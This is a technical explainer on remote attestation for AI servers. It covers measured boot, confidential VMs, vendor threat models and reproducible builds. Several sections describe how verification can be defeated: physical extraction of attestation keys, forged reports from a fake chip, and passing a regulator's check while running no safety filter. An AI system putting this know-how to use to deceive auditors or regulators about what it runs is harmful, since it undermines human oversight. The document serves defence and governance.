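# Remote attestation for AI systems: proving to outsiders what software and firmware a server runs

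## What remote attestation is and which layers it must cover

Remote attestation is a procedure in which a computer uses signed measurements to prove to a distant party what software and firmware it has loaded. Suppose a hospital pays for access to a language model. The provider promises that its server runs the exact model version that passed a safety evaluation, blocks dangerous requests with a filter, and keeps no copy of what the doctors type. The hospital sees only the text it sends and receives, so it needs further evidence from the provider to check these promises.

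Today, outsiders usually rely on a contract for assurance about what a server runs. Ruiloba Portilla (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI*, points out that a company could secretly serve a cheaper model than the one it sold, and that outsiders have no proof that the deployed model is the one safety evaluators tested. Auditors and regulators face the same problem. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, argues that an auditor can partly solve it by running the same check a customer's software would run, which requests evidence from the server and compares it with reviewed code, without seeing any user's conversations.

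Such evidence relies on standard cryptography. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, and for a sound function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two different files that give the same string. A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a private key can compute for a given message and anyone with the matching public key can check. A certificate chain is a series of signed statements, each certifying the next key, that leads from a key the checker already trusts, such as Intel's root key, to the key inside a particular chip.

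A measurement is a hash that the machine computes of a piece of code or configuration before using that code or configuration. In the simplest exchange, the checking party sends the server a nonce, a fresh random number. The server signs its measurements and the nonce with its attestation key, a private key tied to its chip, and sends the result back. The checking party checks the certificate chain, the signature and the nonce, then compares the measurements with reference values, the measurements it expects from approved components. The nonce shows that the signature is new, which rules out a replay of old evidence, but the measurements may date from the last boot.

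The hospital can learn from a match which files the server loaded, but not what those files do. A software hash is meaningful only if the software has been audited or its code is public, according to *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), an article from the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that writes many of the specifications in this field. Someone still has to read the filter's source code and judge whether it works.

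### Who sends what to whom

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, has given the parties and their messages common names. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines the parties as roles.

The attester is the machine that produces evidence, here the AI server. The verifier checks the evidence against an appraisal policy and signs a verdict, called the attestation result. The relying party acts on that result. The hospital uses it to decide whether to send patient records, and the developer of a secret model may use it to decide whether to release the key that decrypts the model's weights on somebody else's hardware.

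The verifier needs information from other parties to judge the evidence. An endorser, normally the chip's manufacturer, vouches for the device or its keys in a signed statement called an endorsement. A reference value provider supplies the expected measurements. The verifier's owner writes the policy for judging evidence, and the relying party's owner writes a separate policy for judging results, so two customers can reasonably act differently on the same result.

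RFC 9334 allows one company to hold several roles. A GPU manufacturer could endorse its own chips, publish the reference values for their firmware and run the verifier, and the relying party would then depend on that company for all three. The RFC also does not specify a protocol or data format, so two products can both follow its architecture and still be unable to read each other's evidence.

Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways to route the messages. In the passport model, the server sends its evidence to the verifier, receives a signed result, and shows that result to any relying party that asks. The relying party has to understand only the result and hold only the verifier's key. In the background-check model, the server sends its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it without inspecting it to a verifier it trusts and receives the result.

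An operator may prefer the passport model because it can reuse a passport and the customer never sees the raw evidence, which lists exact firmware versions that could help an attacker choose an attack. But the customer has to decide how old a passport it will accept. In a background check, the customer can insist on freshly signed evidence, but each check requires a call to the verifier.

The relying party and the verifier can also be one program. Tinfoil, a company that sells private AI inference (inference is running a trained model on users' input), describes such a design in its *Attestation Architecture*. The customer's client software fetches the evidence, follows the certificate chain to the root certificate of the processor's maker, compares the measurements with published ones, and only then sends the prompt. The customer doesn't need anyone else's verdict, but the client has to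 parse whatever format the chip maker chose.

### The layers of an AI server

A server that answers prompts runs code from many hands. From the top down:

| Layer | What it does | Who usually writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights and configuration | The numbers that make up the trained model, and settings such as the system prompt and the filters | The model developer (weights); the service operator (settings) |
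| Inference program | Loads the weights and turns prompts into answers; vLLM is one example | An open-source project or the model developer |
| Container | Packages the inference program with the libraries it needs | The service operator, out of many other people's packages |
| Kernel | The core of the operating system, which controls memory and devices | Linux developers; a distributor such as Ubuntu builds and configures it |
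| Virtual firmware | The first code to run in a virtual machine, equivalent to a PC's BIOS | An open-source project; the cloud provider or the service operator builds it |
| Processor security firmware and microcode | Enforces memory protection, helps to produce evidence, and controls how the chip carries out instructions | Intel or AMD |
| GPU driver and firmware | The driver runs under the kernel, the firmware on the GPU itself | NVIDIA, on the servers discussed here |
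| Network card | Moves data between servers, with firmware of its own | NVIDIA, Intel and others |
| Management controller | A small separate computer through which operators power on, update and repair the server remotely | The server's maker or its supplier |

The order of the layers matters because a breach in one can undo the security of those above it. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) argues for starting from hardware for this reason. For example, a correct hash of the safety filter is worth little if a modified kernel can change the filter in memory after it is hashed.

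The table simplifies the stack. The GPU, the network card and the management controller have their own processors and start their own firmware, so they sit beside the main processor rather than beneath it, and the main processor does not measure that firmware just by booting. There are many such parts. NVIDIA's *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.1*, for a server with eight GPUs, has 25 separately versioned entries, including power supplies from Delta and LiteOn, a Broadcom switch chip, Astera Labs signal repeaters, Intel network adapters, and drives from Samsung, Micron and Kioxia. An earlier edition, *Version 25.02.6*, also has entries for the ConnectX-7 and BlueField-3 network cards. A service operator controls the upper rows of the table and uses most of the rest as delivered.

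### Measuring each stage before it runs

*Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules*, an IETF guide for routers and switches by Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, sets out the basic rule. Each boot stage hashes the next one, records the hash in protected storage, and only then launches it. The firmware hashes the boot loader, and the boot loader hashes the kernel. Settings matter as well as programs. For example, the boot loader from systemd, a widely used suite of Linux system software, can hash the kernel's command line before the kernel starts.

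A malicious kernel can falsify any measurement it takes of later stages, but it cannot change its own, because the boot loader recorded that measurement before the kernel executed its first instruction. The verifier therefore finds a kernel hash it does not recognise and has no reason to believe the later measurements.

The protected storage is a measurement register. On many machines it sits in a trusted platform module (TPM), a security chip that holds keys and hashes; Intel's newer processors offer similar registers to virtual machines. No command writes a chosen value into the register. Software can only extend it:

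$$R_{\text{new}} = H(R_{\text{old}} \,\|\, m)$$

Here $H$ is the hash function, $m$ is the new measurement, and $\|$ means "followed by".

Real registers hold 256 bits or more, so a toy version is easier to follow. Suppose the register holds two digits and starts at 00. The hash puts the old register value before the new measurement to form a four-digit number, divides it by 97 and keeps the remainder. The firmware's measurement is 21, the kernel's is 64 and the configuration's is 35.

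| Step | Old register followed by measurement | New register |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware (21) | 0021 | 21 |
| Kernel (64) | 2164 | 30 |
| Configuration (35) | 3035 | 28 |

A verifier that accepts all three measurements checks for a final value of 28. If the kernel's measurement goes in before the firmware's, the register holds 64, then 19, and ends at 92. The order affects the result because each step mixes in everything that came before it.

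If an attacker swaps in a kernel whose measurement is 65, the register moves to 31 instead of 30 before that kernel runs. The kernel can then extend the register but cannot turn it back. To hide the swap, the attacker needs a measurement that takes the register from 31 to the expected 28. With the toy hash, a minute of arithmetic shows that 32 works, because 3132 leaves a remainder of 28. With SHA-256, nobody knows a feasible way to find such a value. That is why a later stage cannot erase an earlier one, and why a register built on a weak hash would offer no protection.

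The scheme needs two further guarantees from the hardware. First, because restarting the machine returns the register to its initial value, it must be impossible to reset the register without also going back to the first measuring code. Second, that first code must be trustworthy, because nothing measures it. It is a root of trust, which the verifier has to accept based on the manufacturer's endorsement or some other protection outside the measurement chain.

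When the final value fails to match, it gives little information about what went wrong, so the machine also keeps an event log with an entry for every measurement. Fedorkow and colleagues explain that the log needs no signature. The verifier runs the logged hashes through the formula, and if the result matches the signed register, the log is accurate and the verifier can judge each entry separately. This is often the only workable method for a full operating system, because programs start in varying order, so there is no single "good" final value.

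Tinfoil's server extends such a chain to the model weights. The processor measures the virtual firmware and then the kernel with its initial files. The kernel's command line contains a hash of a configuration file, and the boot program checks the file on disk against that hash. The configuration file contains a hash that commits to the weights. The processor never measures the weights, because they load from disk after boot. Instead, the measured software checks them against their hash and rejects any that do not match before the services start.

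The chain of measurements stops early unless each layer checks or measures the next. A speaker at FOSDEM, an open-source developers' conference, noted that the launch measurement of a protected virtual machine omits programs loaded from external storage, so the firmware has to vet or measure them. Different layers can also have different signers. In Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation*, AMD's security processor signs for the hardware and firmware environment, while a software TPM managed by Google covers the boot loader and the kernel. A verifier that relies on the software TPM therefore has to trust Google as well as AMD.

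### Secure boot tells outsiders nothing

People often confuse attestation with secure boot, which also works through the boot chain stage by stage. Secure boot compares each program's signature or hash with lists of allowed and forbidden entries stored on the machine, and refuses to run anything forbidden or unknown. The NSA's *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025) classes it as a local enforcement mechanism that cannot by itself attest its state to an external party. Ruiloba Portilla notes that secure boot hardware needs only a public key that nobody can overwrite, whereas attestation requires the chip to keep a private key secret. Anyone who extracts the private key can forge evidence.

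A valid signature also shows less than a matching measurement. It shows only that an accepted signer once approved the program, so an old version with a known vulnerability passes until somebody adds it to the forbidden list. *Remote Attestation* (Wisehart, 2026) contrasts secure boot, which relies on signed artifacts, with attestation, which relies on signed measurements and can expose a malicious driver even when the driver has a valid signature. By itself, measuring software only logs it and does not block it. Any penalty comes afterwards, when a relying party withholds a certificate, a decryption key or the customer's data.

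The BlackLotus malware, which exploited a flaw in the Windows boot loader, shows the danger of relying on a machine's own report of its settings. According to the NSA, affected machines reported that secure boot was active and enforcing even though the boot loader had lost access to the lists of allowed and blocked software. An outsider can check more reliably by combining secure boot with measured boot, in which the firmware records the secure boot settings in one of the TPM's registers. A verifier can then check those settings using signed evidence that includes the register. The NSA warns administrators that turning on one mechanism does not turn on the other.

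### Trusted execution environments and confidential virtual machines

The evidence described so far covers only what a machine loaded. On an ordinary server, the operator can still access the running program's memory, copy the hospital's records, and change the filter after the evidence is sent. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a processor whose memory the hardware shields from the rest of the machine and from its operator. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, defines a TEE by three properties: unauthorised parties cannot view the data in use inside it, alter that data, or alter the code. Unauthorised parties can include the host's operating system, the administrators and the owner of the building.

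The consortium treats attestation as an optional feature of a TEE, but it reserves the term "confidential computing" for computation in a hardware TEE that provides attestation. Without evidence that the TEE's protection is active, a customer would again have to rely on the contract.

Early TEEs such as Intel's SGX protected a single application, which developers had to write specially for them. A confidential virtual machine (CVM) puts a whole virtual machine inside the TEE, including its kernel. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP both provide CVMs. The hypervisor, the program that creates and runs virtual machines, still allocates memory, disk space and devices, but it can read the CVM's memory only in encrypted form. Ordinary AI software runs in a CVM with few changes, but the customer must also trust an entire kernel.

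The table of layers has no row for the hypervisor or the host's operating system because a CVM is meant to remove both from the trusted computing base (TCB), which is everything that must work correctly for the security claim to hold. Either can still prevent the CVM from running, since TEEs don't guarantee availability.

Large models need GPUs, so the CVM's protection has to extend to them. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes an Intel server on which the CVM and the GPU communicate over an encrypted link, and a remote party checks a signed statement from the processor and a report from the GPU. In RATS terms the server is a composite device, which a verifier can assess only by assessing all its parts. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a large router in which each slot produces its own evidence and a main slot collects it all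 and sends it on. Tinfoil's CVM does the main slot's job and part of the verifier's. It checks every GPU during boot and halts if a check fails, so a client that accepts the CVM's measured code also accepts the results of its GPU checks.

All of this evidence describes the system's state at launch. *Proof of Cloud* (2025), a paper on where confidential virtual machines physically run, lists the contents of this evidence as the processor model, the microcode and the measured launch state. If an attacker exploits a bug in the approved kernel after launch, the launch measurements still match the expected values.

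For a working service, then, a good many items have to exist before the hospital's first request arrives, and they come from different organisations. NVIDIA's *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces* names a producer and a consumer for each interface of a confidential AI server. It also asks that a pass or fail decision come with its reason (a claim, a reference value or a piece of collateral), so that an operator can tell an expired certificate from a tampered kernel. Collateral means the certificates, revocation lists and version-status files needed to check evidence. Combined with the RATS roles, the division of labour looks like this:

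| Item | Who generates it | Who validates it | Who distributes it, and to whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference values for the weights, application, kernel and virtual firmware | Whoever builds the software image, often the service operator or model developer | Auditors who review the source and check the build | The builder, to verifiers and preferably to the public |
| Reference values for chip and device firmware | Intel, AMD, NVIDIA and the other component makers | The verifier, through the maker's signature | The makers, to verifiers |
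| Endorsements and collateral | The manufacturers | The verifier, against root keys it already holds | The manufacturers or caching services, to verifiers |
| Appraisal policy for evidence | The verifier's owner | The relying party or its auditor, if the owner discloses it | The owner, to the verifier |
| Nonce | The verifier, or a relying party that does its own checking | The same party, when the evidence returns | The same party, to the server |
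| Processor evidence | The processor, at the CVM's request | The verifier | The CVM, to the verifier directly or through the relying party |
| GPU evidence | Each GPU | The verifier, or the CVM during boot | The CVM, to the verifier |
| Evidence from network cards, the management controller and other devices | Each device that can sign its own measurements | The verifier | The server or its management controller, to the verifier |
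| Attestation result | The verifier | The relying party, under its own policy | The server (passport) or the verifier, to the relying party |
| Decryption key for the model weights | The model developer or its key service | The key service, which checks the attestation result before release | The key service, to the CVM |

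## Deciding what to prove, to whom and against which attackers

A server cannot attest to "we keep your data private", because no measurement corresponds to that promise. Before collecting reference values or writing an appraisal policy, someone has to restate the promise as specific claims that a verifier can compare with evidence, and say which attackers it should hold against.

The hospital's provider promises to keep no copy of what the doctors type. A checkable version might read: the program that decrypts the hospital's prompts is build H; it runs in a CVM with debugging switched off, on a genuine chip whose firmware is no older than version V; and a reviewer whom the hospital trusts has read build H's source and found no code that stores a prompt or sends it elsewhere. Evidence from the server can support the first two conditions, but the third depends on the reviewer's judgement.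 Debugging must be off because prompts could otherwise leak even though the program's hash matched. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, warns that an attacker can monitor a TEE that runs in debug mode.

How much evidence the hospital needs also depends on whom it suspects. If it fears only outside hackers, it might take the provider's word about the hypervisor, but it can't if it suspects the provider's own administrators. Chip makers themselves say that many of their guarantees don't hold against an attacker who can open the server's case.

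### Four promises restated

| Promise | Relying party | Suspect | What the evidence has to cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Your prompts stay private" | The user's client software | The service operator, the cloud provider and the model developer | All code that handles unencrypted prompts, its logging and network settings, and the protection of the CVM and GPUs |
| "Your weights are safe on our machines" | The developer's key service | The machine's owner and administrators | The code that decrypts the weights, the debug setting, the chip firmware and the GPUs' protection mode |
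| "You get the model you pay for" | The customer | The service operator | The weights, their number format, the system prompt, the inference program and everything beneath that could alter them |
| "The evaluated safeguards are on" | The regulator or its auditor | The company, perhaps with its government's help | The filters and their thresholds, the weights, and the code that sends every request through the filters |

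The claim that prompts stay private must hold against the largest number of possible attackers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that a user who cannot audit the running program still has to trust the model's owner, even if the hardware blocks the cloud provider's access. The hospital doesn't need a hash of the weights for this claim, because weights are numbers that the inference program combines with the prompt, and they can't open a network connection unless the program gives the model tools that do.

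A user can easily check the wrong machine. Gloria Z gives the example of a user who runs an AI agent in a TEE on Amazon's cloud and confirms that it holds exactly the right software. The agent then sends each prompt to Anthropic's servers, outside the TEE. The check was accurate, but it covered only the first server to handle the prompt. An operator who controls routing could also send one chosen user to a compromised server and everyone else to an uncompromised one, so the client has to check the specific server at the other end of its encrypted connection.

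A developer who wants to protect model weights may have to guard against the owner of the hardware, as in NVIDIA's proposed reference architecture for running proprietary models on machines that the customer controls. The developer's key service has to reject bad evidence before it releases the key, because nobody can recall a stolen copy of the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two mistakes that defeat this protection even when the chip has no flaw. One is keeping the key in the cloud provider's own key-management system, which gives the provider the key even though the scheme is meant to protect the weights from it. The other is forgetting to withdraw approval from an old build with a known flaw, which lets an attacker load that build, pass the check and then break in.

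Some models have stricter requirements. The RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights*, cited by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, sets out five security levels. At the top two, which cover attackers up to the most capable states, the TEE must include protection against physical attacks.

The customer who wants the promised model needs integrity more than secrecy, since this customer only cares whether an administrator can swap the weights, not whether the administrator can read them. Ruiloba Portilla notes that a company or a rogue employee can also change a model's behaviour sharply just by editing the system prompt. Even when the hash of the weights matches, the customer may get a coarser model if the server hashes the original 16-bit weights and the program then rounds them to 4 bits to save memory. Gloria Z warns of this kind of error, in which the check comes too early in loading or leaves out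 a property that matters.

A hash of the safety filter shows the regulator that the filter is on the machine, but not that any request passes through it. The company therefore has to prove that, in this build, every request to the model and every answer from it passes through filter F with threshold T. Unless the evaluators recorded hashes of the weights, filter and settings they tested, the regulator can establish what is running but not whether it is what they tested. Evidence from a single machine also cannot show whether the company runs undeclared servers with no filter.

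The developer is the relying party in one row of the table and a suspect in others. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, updated in June 2026, handles such conflicts by listing what each party is trusted to do. The platform operator, for example, is trusted to keep the machine available and launch the CVM correctly, but gets no access to unencrypted weights, keys or memory. The list has no entry for a regulator. The design relies on the model provider to define the approved workload, and the document states that it does not protect against a malicious image from that provider. A regulator who suspects the developer can therefore use the same hardware but needs a different policy.

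### How much code sits inside the boundary

The next choice is which code the relying party will trust and which it will treat as hostile. The trusted code makes up the trusted computing base (TCB), so trusting less code leaves less to audit.

The smallest practical trust boundary contains one process and its libraries but not the operating system, as in SGX. According to the security blog Unmitigated Risk, this design keeps the evidence simple because one program gives one predictable hash. But SGX initially offered 128 megabytes of protected memory, and a model with 70 billion one-byte weights needs about 70 gigabytes, more than 500 times as much. The GPU driver also needs a kernel, which is why Gloria Z accepts a kernel as unavoidable for AI inference.

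A CVM brings that kernel inside the trust boundary, along with the virtual firmware and drivers, but still leaves a lot outside. In its white paper on SEV-SNP, AMD (2020) treats the host's BIOS, the hypervisor, device drivers, other virtual machines and every plug-in device as malicious and possibly working together. AMD trusts its own chip, the security processor inside it and the CVM. Builders can reduce the software inside the boundary by removing package managers, remote login and anything else that can change the system after launch, but they can't remove the channel to the host. Linux kernel documentation describes a misbehaving host as a new and stronger kind of external attacker, because it sits on the same physical machine and controls the CVM's communication.

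Under AMD's list, a GPU starts outside the trust boundary because it is a plug-in device. Bringing it inside means trusting NVIDIA's firmware, which outsiders have little means of judging. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) had to reconstruct the design from scattered pieces before testing it.

According to Unmitigated Risk, each of Amazon's Nitro Enclaves is an isolated virtual machine with no persistent storage, no network access and no access from the host, running on a small, purpose-built hypervisor. This design removes many shared components but keeps Amazon's hypervisor inside the TCB, so it suits a customer who distrusts its own administrators but not one who distrusts Amazon.

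A trust boundary around the whole machine includes the hypervisor, host operating system and BIOS, and therefore anyone with administrator rights. This is clearly worse for keeping prompts private. A regulator may still want it, because evidence from one CVM can show that its own filter is on but not what other CVMs are running. Only a check of the whole machine can show that the hypervisor has not started a second CVM without a filter.

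### Which attackers the chip makers say they stop

With a TEE, the company that runs the chip, the company that secures it and the person whose data it processes are separate parties, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). Attackers can be anywhere in that arrangement.

The CVM's protection should hold against a remote intruder who takes over the host through the network. If the intruder instead exploits a bug in the inference program, the attack happens inside the CVM, and both AMD and NVIDIA leave that defence to whoever built the CVM. A dishonest administrator starts with full control of the host's software but doesn't touch the hardware. An operator with physical access can open the server, attach equipment and take as long as necessary. A state with influence over a chip maker may not need to attack the server if it can get the maker to plant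 a flaw or sign a false certificate.

All three makers say they defend against the administrator. Kleen and Reshetova's *Intel® Trust Domain Extension Linux Guest Kernel Security Specification* says TDX's main goal is to remove the need to trust the host. Google's security review of TDX 1.5 lists the attackers in Intel's threat model as the hypervisor, operating system, BIOS and other virtual machines. AMD assumed in its first two versions of SEV that the hypervisor might have bugs but was not malicious, and began assuming a malicious hypervisor with SEV-SNP.

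The documents are less consistent about physical attacks. Intel's TDX white paper offers protection against limited physical attacks, including capturing and modifying memory contents, but not against replaying old contents. An older AMD paper advertised strong protection against snooping on the memory interface. AMD's 2020 paper covers memory chips that an attacker removes and studies offline, but excludes attacks on memory in a running machine, on the grounds that they are "very complex" and need significant resources. NVIDIA also narrowed its claims, within a year. The August 2025 edition of *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2023) set a goal of stopping "basic physical attacks", including devices that listen on memory connections, and excluded only "sophisticated" ones. NVIDIA's 2026 page excludes all physical attacks.

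| Attacker | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP | NVIDIA confidential computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder or administrator who controls the host's software | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Host that infers secrets from timing and other side effects | Left to the software in the CVM | Mostly excluded | Excluded |
| Operator with physical access | Limited cover; the 2025 attacks excluded | Offline memory covered; running machine excluded | "Basic" attacks covered in 2025; all excluded in 2026 |
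| Host that refuses to run the CVM | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| State that controls the chip maker | Assumes an honest maker | Assumes an honest maker | Assumes an honest maker |

Comparing the table with the four promises shows a gap, because RAND's top two security levels for model weights require protection against physical attacks and none of the three makers now offers it in full.

### What researchers found in 2025 and 2026

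In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and the firm van Schaik published a physical attack called TEE.fail. They said they had extracted cryptographic keys from both Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, in some cases including attestation keys from fully updated machines that verifiers classed as trusted (The Hacker News, 2025). The attestation keys came from Intel's SGX and TDX, according to the news report *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*. The equipment costs under $1,000 (SecurityWeek). AMD had excluded such attacks in 2020 because of the resources they needed, but that reason no longer holds, at least on cost.

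A forger with a stolen attestation key can sign any measurements, along with a fresh nonce, on any computer. The hospital's client would accept the report and send patient records to an ordinary server. A developer's key service would release the weights. An auditor would receive a report showing the approved filter from a machine that runs no filter. GPU evidence gave no additional protection, because trust in the GPU depends on the processor's CVM. TEE.fail demonstrated AI workloads that ran without TEE protection and still passed NVIDIA's attestation.

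An attacker can also forge reports without entering the provider's data center, by buying one affected server and extracting its key at home. A verifier that accepts every genuine chip will accept reports signed with that key.

AMD and Intel declined to treat this as a defect. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no mitigations and refers readers to the threat model. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the affected products as 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors, and continues to exclude such attacks. Two attacks published shortly before, WireTap and Battering RAM, had reached SGX on older Xeon servers. A headline in The Hacker News put the cost of Battering RAM at $50. Intel (2025) responded that it would not issue a CVE, a public identifier used to track vulnerabilities, and that relying parties should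 understand how the machines they trust are physically protected. It also said that an optional memory-integrity mode on newer Xeons can help against Battering RAM.

AMD has since shown some flexibility by releasing fixes for an attack that it again classes as outside its threat model. The attack, covered in AMD's bulletin *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (11 August 2026), could let someone with physical access run their own code on the security processor, which signs SEV-SNP evidence. AMD released the firmware fixes for its EPYC 7003, 8004, 9004 and 9005 server processors between November and December 2025.

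By contrast, AMD and Intel have issued fixes for attacks that need only a dishonest host. Tom's Hardware reports that ETH Zurich researchers used an attack called Fabricked to show that a malicious cloud host could read a CVM's memory and forge AMD attestation reports. AMD assigned it a CVE and issued patches for three processor generations, with public guidance in April 2026. A high-severity bulletin from Intel (2026), also dated 11 August, announces firmware updates for flaws in the TDX module that privileged system software could exploit. A maker's threat model is therefore a fair guide to which flaws it will fix, and a verifier can require the fixed version by checking firmware status.

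Attacks that exploit side effects fall in between. Unmitigated Risk reports that TDXRay, published in 2026, reconstructed users' prompts word for word from TDX virtual machines without breaking any encryption. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) says software inside the TEE can prevent this by following Intel's guidance, and AMD's *TDXRay* puts such techniques outside its threat model. For the hospital, this means the reviewer of build H has to check how the code handles prompts in memory as well as where it sends them.

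### A certificate for a machine that does not exist

TEE.fail extracts one chip's key at a time. A manufacturer's signing key is far more dangerous because of what a verifier can see.

Suppose an attacker obtains the key a manufacturer uses to certify individual chips. On a laptop, they generate a new key pair and sign a certificate that identifies it as the attestation key of a genuine server processor with current firmware. They then fill in a report with the measurements the hospital expects. When the hospital's nonce arrives, the laptop adds it to the report and signs the report with the new key. Every check by the hospital's client succeeds, even though the processor described in the certificate does not exist.

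Even a client that makes no mistakes cannot remotely test the manufacturer's claim that the private key exists only inside a chip. Gloria Z calls this the hardest part of TEE hardware to accept, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic list theft of such keys among the risks that a system inherits from the hardware.

The damage is also harder to contain. If one chip's key leaks, a verifier can reject that key and keep accepting other chips. But someone who can issue certificates can invent a new chip for every request. If the verifier stops accepting the manufacturer's key, it also rejects every genuine chip certified with that key.

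A case from March 2026 lies between the two. A researcher reported extracting a key that decrypts the device-specific SGX keys on Intel's Gemini Lake platform. Intel (2026) said the issue affects only that family of Pentium and Celeron chips and not TDX, and promised to update its attestation service. According to Unmitigated Risk, the flaw can't be patched because the key sits in the hardware. AI servers don't use these processors, but the case shows that keys that protect more than one device can leak too.

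Gloria Z suggests either spreading the trust by requiring keys from several parties or deriving each chip's identity from tiny manufacturing variations that nobody can copy. The second idea would stop a manufacturer from keeping a copy of the chip's key, but somebody would still have to certify which public keys came from real chips.

### When the operator is the suspect

The critics' case is strongest where the suspected party owns the building that houses the server. Unmitigated Risk, whose author supports the technology, argues that the industry took hardware designed for one set of threats and deployed it against another. Intel built SGX for desktop uses such as copy protection, where a successful attacker gained one key or one film. The cloud put many tenants' secrets on shared machines, and AI added model weights that, by Ruiloba Portilla's account, represent billions of dollars of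 investment, so spending $1,000 on equipment is no obstacle to an attacker.

Defenders of confidential computing can reply that it was never meant to be unbreakable. The Confidential Computing Consortium's stated aim, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic quote, is to reduce the platform owner's access until attack is no longer "economically or logically viable". On this view, the question is how much the surrounding measures add to the cost of an attack.

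Guarding the site adds a good deal of protection, but only if the verifier knows which chips are there. Otherwise, an attacker could use a key extracted from a server elsewhere. According to Intel's 2025 statement, a platform's owner can identify the certificates of the machines it controls, and the verifier can then accept only those. This is a reasonable defence for the hospital, whose provider rents space from a large cloud company, because the provider's administrators would need the cloud company's staff to help them. It does much less for a regulator if the company under inspection employs the guards. The regulator would need its own people on site, or cameras that reveal tampering. Ruiloba Portilla lists such cameras as an option but notes that a sophisticated attacker could get around them.

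Using several vendors helps only if a forger has to defeat all of them. TEE.fail needed only one stolen processor key to succeed against a server whose processor attests to its GPUs. Using several brands also doesn't help much against a state. Gloria Z thinks an international agreement probably could not rely on vendors from one country alone, and Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all headquartered in Santa Clara, California.

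Open designs would let outsiders look for planted flaws instead of trusting that there are none. Gloria Z is most hopeful about this approach and cites OpenTitan and Caliptra, two projects that publish designs for security chips, as evidence that the industry will accept it. The main processors are much less open. Even Google's reviewers of TDX could not examine one security-relevant component, MCHECK, because they did not have its source code. A published design also shows only what the factory was supposed to make, so a buyer still needs some assurance that the chip matches it. Revocation, the last of the defenders' answers, works well once somebody knows that a key has leaked, but a forger has every reason to hide the leak.

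This evidence supports the defenders in the hospital's case and, for now, the critics in the regulator's. Those the hospital suspects mostly lack physical access to the servers and have a reputation to lose. A regulator may face a company that has the servers, plenty of time and possibly a government's backing, and current hardware cannot reliably prove what such a company's servers run without inspectors on site. Commercial demand may not change this because, as Gloria Z observes, a company gains little from making its product robust against attackers of that kind.

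## Preparing the application so that its measurement identifies it

The hospital's promise now refers to build H, a program whose source code a trusted reviewer has read. The server's evidence can confirm that build H is running, but not that it was built from the source the reviewer read. The people who prepare the software have to establish that before the server starts.

A hash by itself is only an identifier, a point that *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) traces to a 2004 paper by Sadeghi and Stüble. If the source is public and always compiles to the same binary, a verifier can compile it and calculate the expected hash. If only the binary is public, the verifier can hash and test it. If the program is secret, the verifier has to take the expected hash from the developer, and a match shows only that something with that hash is running. The subtitle of a 2024 FOSDEM talk, *Reproducible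 builds for confidential computing*, describes remote attestation as "worthless" without reproducible builds.

### From source code to a hash that others can recompute

A program's binary depends on the compiler, libraries and base system as well as its own source, so the developer first has to pin each of these dependencies by hash instead of by a label that can be reassigned. A common mistake is to identify a container by its tag. Phala's *Chain of Trust* warns that a tag can point to different images over time, whereas a digest, the hash of the image, always refers to the same one. According to Mithril Security's *Attestation with Trusted Platform Modules*, however, an image saved to a local disk loses the digest it had in the online registry and keeps only an image ID, which is a different hash. A verifier that expects one of these hashes and receives the other will reject the correct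 container.

Pinned inputs don't guarantee an identical output. Arko and Asad (2026), in *Kettle*, list the usual causes: compilers embed the build time, parallel jobs finish in varying order, and linkers record full file paths. A reproducible build removes these differences, so anyone who starts from the same source gets the same binary, bit for bit. Many production systems never achieve this because one irreproducible component is enough to change the final hash.

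A parts list (a software bill of materials) is not enough to show what an image contains. As Lebon (2026) points out in *Reproducible builds in Project Hummingbird*, a builder can publish a harmless list and still put malware in the image. Rebuilding the image from the listed parts exposes this, because the rebuilt image and the published one have different hashes.

If a team can't make its build reproducible, it can use a builder that outsiders trust to sign a record of the build, called provenance. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework for grading such records. In SLSA's *Build* track, level 0 has no requirements and level 1 requires only a record of how the package was built, which helps catch mistakes. At level 2, a hosted build service signs the record, which guards against tampering after the build. At level 3, the build service is also hardened, which guards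 against tampering during the build.

Gloria Z gives GitHub Actions, GitHub's automated build service, as a common choice of trusted builder. The customer then trusts GitHub instead of the provider. Tinfoil uses GitHub to build its image and records the expected measurements in a public log. It also makes the image reproducible, because the log shows only which binary GitHub built, and an auditor has to rebuild the binary to check that it matches the source.

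Kettle runs the build inside a CVM. The build software records the source version, dependencies, compiler and output hashes in an SLSA document. It then puts the document's hash in a field of the attestation report that software can fill, and the processor signs the report. A customer checks one signature and a few hashes instead of repeating the build. The customer still needs to know that the build software is trustworthy, so Arko and Asad made Kettle's own image reproducible. An auditor can rebuild that one image and then use it to check many applications.

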